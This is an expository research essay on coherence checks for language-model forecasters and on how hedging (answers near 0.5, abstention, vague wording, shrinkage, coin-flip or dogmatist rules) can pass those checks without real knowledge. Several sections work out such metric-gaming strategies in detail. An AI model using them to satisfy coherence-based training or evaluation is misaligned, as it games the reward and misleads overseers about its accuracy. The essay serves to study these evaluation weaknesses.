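# Hedging and noncommittal answers as ways to pass coherence checks

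## Coherence checks and the three forms of hedging

A coherence check tests whether answers to logically related questions obey a rule of logic or probability, without requiring anyone to know which answers are right. If a forecaster gives a bill a 70% chance of passing and a 50% chance of failing, at least one of those numbers is wrong, and anyone can see this before the vote. Researchers apply such checks mainly to language models, the systems behind chatbots, and some now propose training models on them. But a forecaster who answers 50% to both questions passes, and one who declines to answer either leaves nothing to check. Both may be hedging, which means giving an answer that commits to less than the answerer's information supports. Can a system pass coherence checks by saying little, and do the usual penalties for saying little prevent this?

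### Why grade answers by coherence

Graders usually compare an answer with an outcome label, a record of whether an event happened or a claim is true. A forecast about 2035 has no label yet, and a question beyond human competence may never have one that anyone could verify. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed coherence checks (they write "consistency checks") to find mistakes in models that outperform their human evaluators.

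In chess, for example, an engine's results show how strong it is, but no human plays well enough to correct its rating of a single position. A novice can still see that a position without pawns or castling is worth the same after the board is given a quarter turn. Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 such positions, rotated and mirrored them, and had Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman engine, rate every version on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). The ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in about a fifth of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of them. Each gap proves that the engine misjudged at least one of the boards, though not which one. But an engine that gave equivalent boards the same rating every time could still be wrong about all of them.

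Forecasts have the same structure, with the added difficulty that nobody can check their accuracy until the outcome is known. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked models for the probabilities of stock returns, including some for single trading days in 2027, 2030 and 2035. The coherence of those answers could be measured immediately, although nobody can score their accuracy yet.

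So far, more coherent models have tended to be more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar ranked 15 models by coherence and by accuracy on next-day returns, where outcomes were available, and found a rank correlation of 0.91. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, pooled ten kinds of check and found correlations with accuracy between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the question set and how they measured violations. They point out that this is partly because better models do better at both. These correlations also come from models that nobody had trained to pass the checks, so they are a weak basis for predicting what happens once somebody does. A forecaster can be perfectly coherent without being accurate. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of one who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

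### Negation, paraphrase and conjunction

Write p(A) for the probability that a forecaster states for event A. The simplest check is negation. Fluri and colleagues asked whether over half of the US Senate will be women in 2035, and separately whether half or less of it will be. Exactly one of these must turn out true, so

$$p(A) + p(\text{not } A) = 1.$$

The paraphrase check asks one question in two wordings. "Will the Cavendish banana's share of global exports fall below 50% by 2035?" should get the same answer as a question about whether, before 2035, the Cavendish's contribution to the world's banana exports will drop under half. If A and B mean the same thing, then

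$$p(A) = p(B).$$

Conjunction takes three questions. Paleka and colleagues pair a question about whether the United States will pass a certain law on artificial intelligence before 2028 with one about whether Canada will adopt a national AI policy by then, and add a third about whether both will happen. The rule is

$$\max(p(A) + p(B) - 1,\ 0) \;\le\; p(A \text{ and } B) \;\le\; \min(p(A),\ p(B)).$$

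The upper limit holds because two events can't be more likely to happen together than either one is alone. The lower limit holds because the total probability can't exceed 1. If A has probability 0.7 and B has 0.6, they must overlap by at least 0.3, so any answer between 0.3 and 0.6 passes. Negation and paraphrase therefore require an equality, while conjunction only requires an answer within a range, so the three rules place quite different demands on a forecaster who knows nothing. Paleka and colleagues also test seven other rules.

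A forecaster could obey all three rules on a few questions and still contradict itself elsewhere. Under the stricter, full standard, a set of stated probabilities is coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them.

### The arbitrage metric

Real forecasts almost never satisfy an equality exactly. A model may give a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next, and that difference is too small to justify discarding the model. So a check needs to measure how large a violation is, and the usual measure comes from betting. It treats the stated probabilities as prices at which the forecaster will buy or sell bets that each pay 1 if their event happens. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that the probabilities are coherent exactly when no bettor can guarantee a profit against them. A set of bets that does guarantee a profit is called a Dutch book, and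 the size of that profit is an arbitrage metric.

If a forecaster states 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its negation, a bettor can sell half a unit of each bet, collect 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.55, and pay out 0.50 whatever happens. The sure profit is 0.05 per unit staked. Andrews and Sarkar use this version and have a computer search all possible combinations of bets. Their long-range stock questions yielded average profits of 0.007 to 0.008. On next-day returns, profits across the 15 models ranged from 0.002 to 0.199, about a hundredfold difference, while the models' accuracy scores barely differed.

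Paleka and colleagues let the forecaster's prices move as the bettor trades. Their bettor faces a market maker who rewards a trader for moving a price from p to p′ with log p′ − log p if the event happens, and with log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it doesn't. The bettor moves the two prices to a coherent pair, q and 1 − q, and picks q so that the total profit is the same either way. For the negation check the result has a closed form:

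$$V = -2\log\left(\sqrt{p(A)\,(1-p(\text{not } A))} + \sqrt{(1-p(A))\,p(\text{not } A)}\right).$$

If a forecaster states 0.5 and 0.6, the bettor moves the prices to about 0.449 and 0.551 and earns roughly 0.0102 whichever way the event turns out. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when V reaches 0.01, so this pair narrowly fails. They chose that threshold because it corresponds to giving the Republican and Democratic parties a combined 110% chance of winning the presidency. A forecaster who states 0.5 and 0.51 has a violation of about 0.0001 and passes easily.

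The two versions differ in a way that matters for hedging. On the logarithmic metric, a discrepancy of a given size produces the smallest violation when the probabilities are near the middle of the scale. For example, the pair 0.5 and 0.6 and the pair 0.89 and 0.01 both miss a total of 1 by 0.1, and the fixed-price metric gives 0.05 for each. The logarithmic metric gives about 0.057 for 0.89 and 0.01, more than five times its value for 0.5 and 0.6.

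### Scores that use outcomes

Once events have resolved, graders can use more familiar scores that compare forecasts with outcomes. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. (The original 1950 version adds up the squared errors for both "yes" and "no", so its values are twice as large.) The logarithmic score is −log of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 0.8 scores about 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it doesn't, and a forecaster who states 0 for an event that then occurs gets an infinitely bad score.

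*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as proper if no other number gives a forecaster a better expected score than the probability she believes, and as strictly proper if every other number gives her a worse one. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper, so a forecaster who believes 0.8 should expect a worse score if she reports 0.6 or 0.95.

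Glenn Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, designed his score to discourage hedging. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that grading schemes tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", because it was often easier to work out how a forecast would affect one's score than to analyse the weather. His remedy was a proper score, under which honest probabilities do best. But calculating it requires knowing the outcome, which someone who resorts to a coherence check doesn't know. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) therefore treats proper scores and coherence checks as complements. Proper scores need external data on outcomes, while coherence checks need only the model's own answers, and a model can do well on either while failing the other.

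### What counts as hedging

Brier counted as hedging any forecast that departs from what the forecaster thinks, including an exaggerated one. In the narrower sense that matters for coherence checks, a hedge is an answer that commits to less than the answerer believes. Whether an answer is a hedge therefore depends on what the answerer knows. Someone who says 0.5 about the next toss of a fair coin is not hedging, because no information would support a firmer answer. Someone with ordinary schooling who says 0.5 when asked whether Paris is the capital of France is hedging. So is an astronomer who says 0.5 when asked whether a large asteroid will hit the Earth next week, although that answer hardly sounds cautious. An observer can't tell from the number alone whether someone is hedging.

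Suppose a forecaster's evidence supports a probability of 0.9 that a strike will close a port next month. The forecaster can commit to less than the evidence supports in three ways.

- **Probabilities near 0.5.** The forecaster says 0.6 for closure and 0.4 for the port staying open. These add up to 1, so the negation check finds nothing wrong. When a system moves all its probabilities toward 0.5 by a common factor, the hedge is called shrinkage.
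- **Abstention.** The forecaster says "I don't know" to both questions, and there are no numbers to compare.
- **Vague wording.** The forecaster says that disruption remains a real possibility, though much depends on the talks. That is compatible with a closed port and with an open one. It is also compatible with whatever equally loose reply the forecaster gives to the opposite question.

The format of the test largely determines which of these hedges a system can use. Andrews and Sarkar demanded a probability to four decimal places and repeated the question whenever a model refused, so a model could hedge only by shrinkage. In another experiment, Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether suspects should get bail and let it answer YES, NO or UNDECIDED. Among 1,560 suspects, they found 78 cases where the model denied bail but granted it when the suspect's criminal record was made worse.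 A model that always answered UNDECIDED would have produced no such cases. Free-form conversation permits all three hedges, and in practice they are mixed.

Several kinds of reticence look like hedging but aren't. The most important is honest uncertainty, where the answerer doesn't have enough information to answer. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, trained a model partly on statements about invented people and objects and treated a probability of about 0.5 on those statements as the honest reply. This seems right, since there was nothing for the model to know. Distinguishing honest uncertainty from hedging requires independent evidence of what the answerer knows, and getting that evidence for a language model is itself a research problem.

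Hedging concerns questions of fact that the answerer is free to answer. It differs from caution about harmful requests. A model that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent may be able to answer in full, but it refuses in order to keep the answer from the user. Hedging also differs from evasion on contested opinions. A chatbot that won't state whether capital punishment is wrong is usually following its developer's policy on neutrality, and no later event will settle the question. These cases can be hard to tell apart in practice because "I can't comment on that" reads the same whatever the reason for it, so a simple count of refusals will lump them together.

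### From measuring coherence to rewarding it

A model gains nothing by hedging on a coherence check that is used only for measurement. But training strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, so if developers use the check as a training signal and noncommittal answers score well, the model can drift toward them without any plan to deceive. Hedging that arises this way is strategic hedging, whether or not the model reasons about the reward.

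Several groups now want to use coherence in training. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should optimise language models for agreement among their own answers, since grading each answer separately misses many failures. Andrews proposes using the guaranteed betting profit as a penalty, which requires no labels. Neither presents coherence as sufficient. Andrews wants the penalty to supplement other training signals, and Pres and colleagues warn that models may settle into "overly conservative behaviors that trivially avoid contradiction". Paleka and colleagues concede that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the negation and paraphrase checks, but they expect a wide variety of checks to be harder to pass without a consistent picture of the world. Even so, they worry that a model trained on coherence would learn to satisfy the metric without forecasting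 better. They have some evidence for this. When they adjusted a model's forecasts to remove the arbitrage on a given check, coherence on that check rose but accuracy did not reliably improve.

Dragonevskiy trained a small language model on factual questions while also penalising the profit a bettor could make from its probabilities. In two of four runs, the model became far more coherent, but its probabilities stopped tracking the truth. This failure took two forms. Either every probability was 0.5, or the probabilities were extreme and mutually consistent but no longer matched the facts.

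The second form complicates the obvious remedy, an informativeness penalty, which is a term in the training objective that penalizes indecisive, vague or missing answers. Pres and colleagues recommend something similar, training for consistency together with objectives that reward helpfulness and specificity. Such a penalty should discourage a model from answering 0.5 to everything, but it would not by itself discourage the model from being confidently and coherently wrong.

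## Which checks an uninformed forecaster passes

A forecaster could answer 0.5 to every question without reading it. Checking those answers against the ten rules that Paleka and colleagues test shows how strict each rule is.

Negation, Paraphrase and And (the conjunction check) appeared above. Most of the other seven split an event into parts. Consequence covers pairs such as "the party wins a majority" and "the party wins a seat", where the first can't happen without the second. The But check divides "A or B" into A and the cases where B happens without A. Cond requires the chance of A times the chance of B given A to equal the chance of both. CondCond does the same with three events. ExpEvidence requires p(A) to be the average of its values with and without B, weighted by how likely B is. The last column of the table is for a slightly cleverer forecaster, described below.

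| Check | Rule | 0.5 to everything | Result | Coin-flip forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | p(A) + p(not A) = 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | passes | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |
| Paraphrase | p(A) = p(B), if B rewords A | 0.5 = 0.5 | passes | 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Consequence | p(A) ≤ p(B), if A implies B | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 | passes | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 |
| AndOr | p(A) + p(B) = p(A or B) + p(A and B) | 1 = 1 | passes | 1 = 0.75 + 0.25 |
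| And | max(p(A) + p(B) − 1, 0) ≤ p(A and B) ≤ min(p(A), p(B)) | 0 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 0.5 | passes | 0 ≤ 0.25 ≤ 0.5 |
| Or | max(p(A), p(B)) ≤ p(A or B) ≤ min(1, p(A) + p(B)) | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 1 | passes | 0.5 ≤ 0.75 ≤ 1 |
| But | p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B but not A) | 0.5 against 1 | fails | 0.75 = 0.5 + 0.25 |
| Cond | p(A) × p(B given A) = p(A and B) | 0.25 against 0.5 | fails | 0.25 = 0.25 |
| CondCond | p(A) × p(B given A) × p(C given A and B) = p(A and B and C) | 0.125 against 0.5 | fails | 0.125 = 0.125 |
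| ExpEvidence | p(A) = p(A given B) × p(B) + p(A given not B) × (1 − p(B)) | 0.5 = 0.25 + 0.25 | passes | 0.5 = 0.25 + 0.25 |

Paleka and colleagues say that an uninformed forecaster passes the Negation, Paraphrase and ExpEvidence checks. Working through their other formulas shows that it also passes Consequence, AndOr, And and Or, so it passes seven of the ten checks.

A forecaster that gives A, B, "A and B" and "A or B" each a probability of 0.5 passes the extra checks because those answers are consistent with each other. They imply that A and B either both happen or both fail to happen. That would be an odd belief about an American energy law and a Canadian AI policy, but it breaks no rule of probability. The forecaster fails only when a check includes a question that this belief requires it to answer with something other than 0.5. For example, "B but not A" should get 0 and "B given A"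 should get 1.

All three failing scores are well above 0.01, the threshold at which a check fails. For the But check, the bettor in the logarithmic arbitrage metric moves the prices of A and "B but not A" from 0.5 to 1/3, and the price of "A or B" from 0.5 to 2/3. If neither event happens, the first two trades earn log(4/3) each and the third loses log(3/2), for a total score of log(32/27), or about 0.170. The other two possible outcomes give the same total. The scores for Cond and CondCond are 0.069 and 0.185.

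Even so, this forecaster scores better than a real one. Its average violation over the ten checks is 0.042, while OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, averaged about 0.06 on both question sets that Paleka and colleagues used and broke the negation rule more than half the time. o1-mini is well out of date, but a measure that ranks it below a forecaster who doesn't read the questions can't be measuring forecasting ability alone.

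### The coin-flip forecaster

The three checks that catch the 0.5 forecaster won't catch a forecaster that uses a little logic. Suppose it treats every base question (one that isn't a combination of other questions) as the toss of a separate fair coin, and works out compound questions from their form. Then "A and B" gets 0.25, because two tosses both come up heads a quarter of the time. "A or B" gets 0.75, "B but not A" gets 0.25, and "B given A" stays at 0.5 because the tosses are independent.

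In general, n base questions have 2ⁿ possible combinations of answers, and this forecaster considers them all equally likely. The probability of any compound event E is then a matter of counting:

$$p(E) = \frac{\text{number of combinations in which } E \text{ is true}}{2^n}.$$

For example, "at least two of these three things will happen" is true in four of the eight combinations, so the coin-flip forecaster gives it a probability of 0.5. This forecaster passes all ten checks with no violation (last column of the table).

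To do this, the forecaster has to parse the wording of the questions, but it needs no knowledge of the world. In the dataset of Paleka and colleagues, the conjunctions contain the phrase "both of the following", and the conditional questions open with words like "Given" or "Conditional on". The forecaster can recognize these phrases without knowing anything about energy law, Canada or the revenues of the space industry, which are the topics of the sample questions.

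A forecaster could also use a biased coin, giving every base question 0.3 and computing coherent answers in the same way, but it would have to notice when one question negates another and give the negation 0.7. This isn't always easy, since "Will the bill fail?" negates "Will the bill pass?" without containing the word "not". A fair coin gives both questions 0.5, so the forecaster can overlook a simple negation and still pass.

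### Relations that the wording doesn't reveal

The procedure fails when base questions depend on each other in ways their grammar doesn't show. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win an election. Treating each candidate as a separate coin flip gives each a probability of 0.5, for a total of 1.5. A bettor who sells the forecaster a bet on each candidate at these odds, with each bet paying 1 if that candidate wins, collects 1.50 and pays out 1. The sure profit is 0.50, or about 0.17 per bet. A forecaster with no view about the candidates must give each a probability of 1/3 to be coherent.

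Real systems make this mistake too. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) gives the example of an audit of Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. When auditors asked about three mutually exclusive labels one at a time, Jev's probabilities added up to 1.14 on average.

The stock-return test of Andrews and Sarkar depends on the same kind of relation. They divide a stock's next-day return into four ranges, from a large fall to a large rise, and ask about every combination of these ranges except the impossible event and the certain one, which makes 14 events. A forecaster who says 0.5 to everything is less coherent than all 15 models, with an arbitrage profit of 0.25 compared with 0.199 for the least coherent model. But a forecaster who notices that the four ranges are exclusive, and gives each of them 1/4, has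 a profit of exactly zero. Its Brier score is 0.214 whatever the stock does. The models scored between 0.197 and 0.216, so this forecaster would have been more coherent than all of them and more accurate than the worst, without using the price history.

Paleka and colleagues expect that a forecaster will find it hard to pass a wide variety of checks without a consistent model of the world, and they are partly right. Asking about both an invasion of Vienna and an invasion of Austria tests whether the forecaster knows that Vienna is in Austria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a more abstract example. Nothing can be both red and green all over, and a person who bets against this is certain to lose, even though formal logic alone doesn't establish it. A large and varied set of questions will contain many such relations, and a forecaster who recognised them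 all would know a good deal about geography, law and the meanings of ordinary words.

But this is knowledge of how questions are related, not of how any of them will turn out. A forecaster could know every border in Europe and have no idea whether an army will cross one. The grader can also test only the relations it knows, so the forecaster doesn't need to know any others. And Andrews and Sarkar found that much of the remaining difficulty is keeping track of the answers. When they asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, about all 14 events in a single prompt, its incoherence fell almost to the level that rounding would produce, even though the prompt put the questions together without adding any information about the stock.

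Mathematics is an exception. A theorem is true in every possible world, so its only coherent probability is 1, and a forecaster who says 0.5 because it can't find the proof is strictly incoherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that 0.5 still seems more reasonable than full confidence for someone who knows nothing about the theorem's status. But a grader can penalise this answer only after establishing that the theorem is true, and by then the grader has an outcome label and no longer needs a coherence check.

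### De Finetti's theorem

A grader cannot make the coin-flip forecaster fail by adding more rules if the questions stay the same. This follows from the theorem behind the arbitrage metric, which goes back to de Finetti's *La prévision* (1937).

Take the events that a forecaster has given probabilities to, E₁ to Eₙ, and list every combination of outcomes that logic allows. Call each combination a world. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in world j and 0 if it doesn't. A bettor who stakes bᵢ on event i (a negative stake is a bet against it) gains or loses bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) in world j. The most she can guarantee, per unit of total stake, is

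$$L(p) = \max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\ \min_j\ \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i).$$

This is the full fixed-price arbitrage metric. Andrews and Andrews and Sarkar write it as a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. But the number of worlds can double with each new question, and thirty unrelated questions allow more than a billion, so the full test is practical only for fairly small sets of events.

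The theorem is that L(p) = 0 exactly when someone could assign a weight πⱼ to each world, with no weight negative and all of them adding up to 1, such that every stated probability is the total weight of the worlds in which its event happens:

$$p_i = \sum_j M_{ij}\,\pi_j \quad \text{for every } i.$$

One half of the proof is easy. If such weights exist, the profit from every bet, and so from any combination of bets, averages zero over the worlds under those weights. A profit that averages zero can't be positive in every world, so no Dutch book exists. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this half to Kemeny and Lehman, who proved it independently in 1955.) For the other half, the forecaster's answers can be treated as a point in n-dimensional space, where the coherent answers form a solid shape with flat faces. If the forecaster's point lies outside that shape, a flat surface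 separates the two, and the direction perpendicular to that surface gives the bettor's stakes.

By the same geometry, L(p) also equals the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent ones, where distance means the largest change to any single answer. For the three candidates at 0.5, the nearest coherent answers are 1/3 each, a change of about 0.17, which is the profit calculated above.

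From this Andrews concludes that if a model passes, no further test of the same data can reject it as irrational. Every rule of probability holds for every probability distribution, so answers that come from a single distribution obey all the rules, including those nobody has thought to test. New questions may still reveal a forecaster's incoherence, and Andrews and Sarkar note that adding events never lowers the measured incoherence. But as long as the new questions combine the old events, the theorem guarantees that coherent answers exist, and the coin-flip forecaster has a method for finding them.

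The theorem also allows any choice of weights. The coin-flip forecaster spreads them evenly, but a dogmatist can pick one world for no reason, put all the weight on it and answer 0 or 1 to every question. The forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by 150% is a dogmatist. So is one who tosses a coin for each base question, treats the results as fact and answers the compound questions accordingly. Both pass every check. On the 14 stock-return events, a dogmatist who is certain of the wrong range has a worse Brier score (0.571) than the forecaster who gives each range 1/4 (0.214), but the two are equally coherent.

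Kato finds the same limit when he asks what a set of answers can reveal about calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, if nobody has recorded any outcomes. The answers can give at most a lower bound on how bad the calibration must be. This bound is zero for a forecaster who is always coherent, even if its answers are unrelated to the truth, and Kato insists on reading a zero as "not refuted". Answers to a single question can never be refuted, unless the event is certain or impossible, because each outcome might be random with exactly the forecast probability. When answers conflict, the bound can be substantial. Kato tested four prediction systems on two datasets in a preregistered study, and all seven bounds in the confirmatory stage were positive, ranging from 0.029 to 0.194.

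He also gives an example in which the less accurate of two forecasters does better on a coherence check. Suppose an event happens half the time, and one forecaster always knows whether it will. It correctly answers 1 or 0 when asked whether the event will happen, but always answers 0.5 when asked whether it won't. Both sets of answers are perfectly calibrated, but they fail the negation check every time because each pair adds up to 1.5 or 0.5 instead of 1. The coin-flip forecaster, which answers 0.5 to both questions, passes every time, but its Brier score is 0.25, twice as bad as the other forecaster's 0.125.

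### Why coherent models have been more accurate

Coherence and accuracy have nevertheless gone together in practice. Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91, and Paleka and colleagues obtained correlations as high as 0.92 for a single check, Cond, on questions from prediction platforms.

How well arbitrage violations tracked accuracy varied a lot between checks. On questions generated from news articles, they tracked it best for the three checks that the 0.5 forecaster fails, with correlations of 0.63 for But, 0.71 for Cond and 0.75 for CondCond. The other seven averaged about 0.03. For Negation the correlation was −0.36, so forecasters who obeyed the rule more closely tended to be less accurate. The gap was smaller on the platform questions, where the correlation for But was only 0.20. The number of forecasters was small, so some of this may be luck, but it is roughly what you'd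 expect if the seven easier checks don't distinguish well between an informed forecaster and a cautious one.

The correlation between coherence and accuracy also depends on which forecasters are in the sample. Paleka and colleagues took care to leave out those with a Brier score worse than 0.25, because including them would have unfairly strengthened the correlation. A forecaster who always says 0.5 scores exactly 0.25 and would stay in the sample, with the best coherence and accuracy no better than anyone else's. A few such forecasters would weaken the correlation considerably.

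Part of the link between coherence and accuracy is purely mechanical, as Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, explains. He gave seven recent models short sets of records, such as the past reliability of a news source, and asked each model for the probability of a claim. In separate prompts he asked for the pieces from which one can calculate that probability: how likely it is that the source is careful, and how likely the claim is if the source is careful or careless. Every item had a known correct answer. Within each model, larger gaps between the direct answer and the recombined one went with larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Some such relation has to hold, because

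$$\text{gap} \;\le\; \text{error of the direct answer} + \text{error of the recombined answer},$$

with everything measured in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). As with the chess positions, though, agreement proves little: the inequality puts no limit on how wrong two matching answers can be. A model that answered 0.5 throughout would have no gap at all on the items where the source is either careful or careless. (On the items with three possible causes it would get caught, because its pieces would recombine to 0.75.)

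Some of the things that make the models incoherent also make them inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar added irrelevant remarks to their prompts, including one about a phone battery at 70%, and most of these made GPT-OSS-120B significantly less coherent. Forecasts that shift in response to such remarks are probably less accurate too, although Andrews and Sarkar didn't test this. General ability also affects both coherence and accuracy, but it doesn't seem to explain the whole connection between them. When Paleka and colleagues used models' error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, to predict forecasting accuracy, the correlations were 0.38 on the news questions and 0.55 on the platform questions. Pooled coherence scores predicted accuracy somewhat better on both sets of questions.

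FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* (2026) describes a looser check that had a rank correlation of 0.85 with accuracy across nine forecasting agents. An AI model reviewed each agent's forecasts for signs of an inconsistent worldview and repaired them, and the agent's score was the amount of probability the reviewer had to move. In one example, an agent puts the chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine at 8%, and the chance that it invades Austria at 7%. Those numbers break no law of probability, but together they imply that if Russia invades another European country, it will almost certainly be Austria. Spotting the problem takes some knowledge of Europe, so this measure can detect mistakes that a strict coherence check misses, but it also depends on the reviewer's own beliefs about the world.

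FutureSearch acknowledges that an agent who answered 50% to everything "would be perfectly consistent and useless", and says that the measure relies on forecasts being individually reasonable. Calling this agent perfectly consistent is too generous. If it gives 50% to both an invasion in general and an invasion of Austria, its forecasts imply that Austria is certain to be the target if there is an invasion, which is a more extreme form of the Austria problem. A reviewer with common sense ought to object to these forecasts, even though they pass the strict Consequence check because 0.5 is no greater than 0.5.

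The more important argument in FutureSearch's piece is that being coherent and wrong takes effort, because the errors in all the forecasts would have to be coordinated. This seems right for agents that research each question separately and try to answer it. Their errors have different causes, so their forecasts contradict each other. But the coin-flip forecaster coordinates its errors effortlessly by applying one rule to every question. Models have little reason to adopt such a rule until somebody trains them to pass the checks.

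## When moving toward 0.5 lowers measured incoherence

The coin-flip forecaster has no information to lose by answering 0.5. A model worth training usually has some information, but its answers are noisy, and its probabilities for a question and its negation don't quite sum to 1. It can lower its measured incoherence by moving every answer part of the way toward 0.5. Likely events still get higher probabilities than unlikely ones, so the hedge is less conspicuous than answering 0.5 every time.

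### The shrinkage calculation

Suppose a forecaster believes that event A has probability p. It reports p + e₁ for A and 1 − p + e₂ for not-A, where e₁ and e₂ are errors. The negation gap, the amount by which the two reports miss a total of 1, is

$$g = (p + e_1) + (1 - p + e_2) - 1 = e_1 + e_2.$$

The belief p cancels out. Only the errors are left, and the gap would be the same if the forecaster believed 0.5 or 0.95.

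Now let the forecaster replace each report r with

$$r' = 0.5 + k\,(r - 0.5),$$

where k lies between 0 and 1. At k = 1 nothing changes, and at k = 0 every answer is 0.5. The new gap is kg, and its square is k²g². Shrinkage reduces the information in the answers too, since the distance between a likely event and an unlikely one also falls by the factor k, but the negation check takes no account of that.

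Suppose a forecaster gives 0.9 for A and 0.3 for not-A. The table shows how the logarithmic arbitrage metric, on which a check fails at 0.01, changes as the two reports shrink toward 0.5. The last two columns give the sum of the two reports' Brier scores, and the bottom row shows an alternative to shrinkage, discussed below.

| Reports for A and not-A | Gap | Arbitrage metric | Result | Summed Brier score if A happens | If A doesn't |
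|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 (k = 1) | 0.20 | 0.067 | fails | 0.10 | 1.30 |
| 0.7 and 0.4 (k = 0.5) | 0.10 | 0.011 | fails | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 and 0.45 (k = 0.25) | 0.05 | 0.003 | passes | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 (k = 0) | 0 | 0 | passes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 (repaired) | 0 | 0 | passes | 0.08 | 1.28 |

Halving the distance from 0.5 cuts the violation to about a sixth. Because the metric squares the gap, halving it would alone cut the violation to a quarter. The rest of the reduction comes from the metric penalizing a given gap less near the middle of the scale. The pair still narrowly fails at k = 0.5, but it would pass at any k below about 0.48.

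Shrinking a forecaster's answers toward 0.5 reduces their incoherence regardless of why they disagree. Potash asked some of his questions in three wordings to separate the incoherence that varies with the wording from the part that persists. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26 in log-odds, but the persistent part was 0.11 for GLM and 0.28 for Gemini. Averaging several answers would remove much of GLM's incoherence and less of Gemini's, because averaging only cancels noise, while shrinkage also reduces the persistent part.

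Some shrinkage is simply good statistics. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, draw on a theory of human judgement called the Bayesian Sampler. In this theory a person estimates a probability by drawing N mental samples from an underlying belief θ and combining them with a prior, a starting assumption centred on 0.5 whose strength is β. The average estimate is

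$$k\theta + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad k = \frac{N}{N + 2\beta},$$

and its variance is k²θ(1 − θ)/N, which shows the same k² as above. With β = 1, someone who has drawn ten samples uses k = 0.83 and someone who has drawn two uses k = 0.5. The second person has good reason to stay near the middle, so this is honest uncertainty. It would become hedging if a reward for coherence pushed k below what the evidence supports.

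### Checks on which shrinkage backfires

The gap also scales with k on the Paraphrase and AndOr checks, because a forecaster who always says 0.5 satisfies both exactly. That forecaster fails the But check, and there shrinkage makes coherent forecasts incoherent. For example, suppose a forecaster gives A 0.6, "B but not A" 0.2 and "A or B" 0.8. At k = 0.5 these become 0.55, 0.35 and 0.65, so the first two add up to 0.90 when they should add up to 0.65. In general, if the forecasts were coherent before shrinkage, the first two will add up to (1 − k)/2 more than the third.

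Zhu and Griffiths found errors of this shape in GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two LLaMA-2 models, all now old. They asked the models for probabilities involving 24 pairs of weather and political events, then combined the answers into expressions that should equal zero. The errors were larger when added terms outnumbered subtracted ones by more, as they would be if the models were already shrinking their answers toward 0.5. A rival theory, in which random noise corrupts each mental sample, predicts the same pattern, and they accept that their results don't rule it out.

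A mixture of checks should therefore limit shrinkage, though not eliminate it. Suppose each answer has an independent error with a standard deviation of σ = 0.1, and the penalty is the squared gap. On negation the expected penalty is 2k²σ², which is smallest at k = 0. On the But check it is

$$3k^2\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-k)^2}{4},$$

which is smallest at k = 1/(1 + 12σ²), or about 0.89. If the grader uses the two checks equally often, the best k is about 0.83. So the forecaster still gains by shrinking, but by much less than on negation alone.

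The forecaster can avoid even this limit by shrinking toward the coin-flip answers, which are 0.25 for "B but not A" and 0.75 for "A or B". Those answers are coherent, so the gap scales with k again. This works in general because the fixed-price arbitrage metric is the distance to the nearest coherent answers. Suppose a forecaster moves its answers toward any coherent set of answers, keeping a fraction k of the original distance. Applying the same move to the nearest coherent answers leaves them coherent. The guaranteed profit is therefore at most k times its original value, however many events the grader asks about.

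The same argument applies to moving toward certainty, because a dogmatist's answers are also coherent. But on the logarithmic metric, this lowers the violation more slowly. Moving 0.9 and 0.3 three quarters of the way toward 1 and 0 gives 0.975 and 0.075, with a violation of 0.014, which still fails the check. Moving them the same proportion of the way toward 0.5 lowers the violation to 0.003.

### Repairing the answers instead

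A forecaster who sees that 0.9 and 0.3 add up to 1.2 instead of 1 can subtract 0.1 from each and report 0.8 and 0.2. This step, which mathematicians call a projection, gives the coherent answers nearest to the original ones in straight-line distance.

Making incoherent forecasts coherent can also improve their score. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved that for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set gets a better total score whatever happens. This holds for every continuous, strictly proper scoring rule. The closest coherent set is one that scores better, if distance is measured in a way that suits the rule. For the Brier score, that is straight-line distance.

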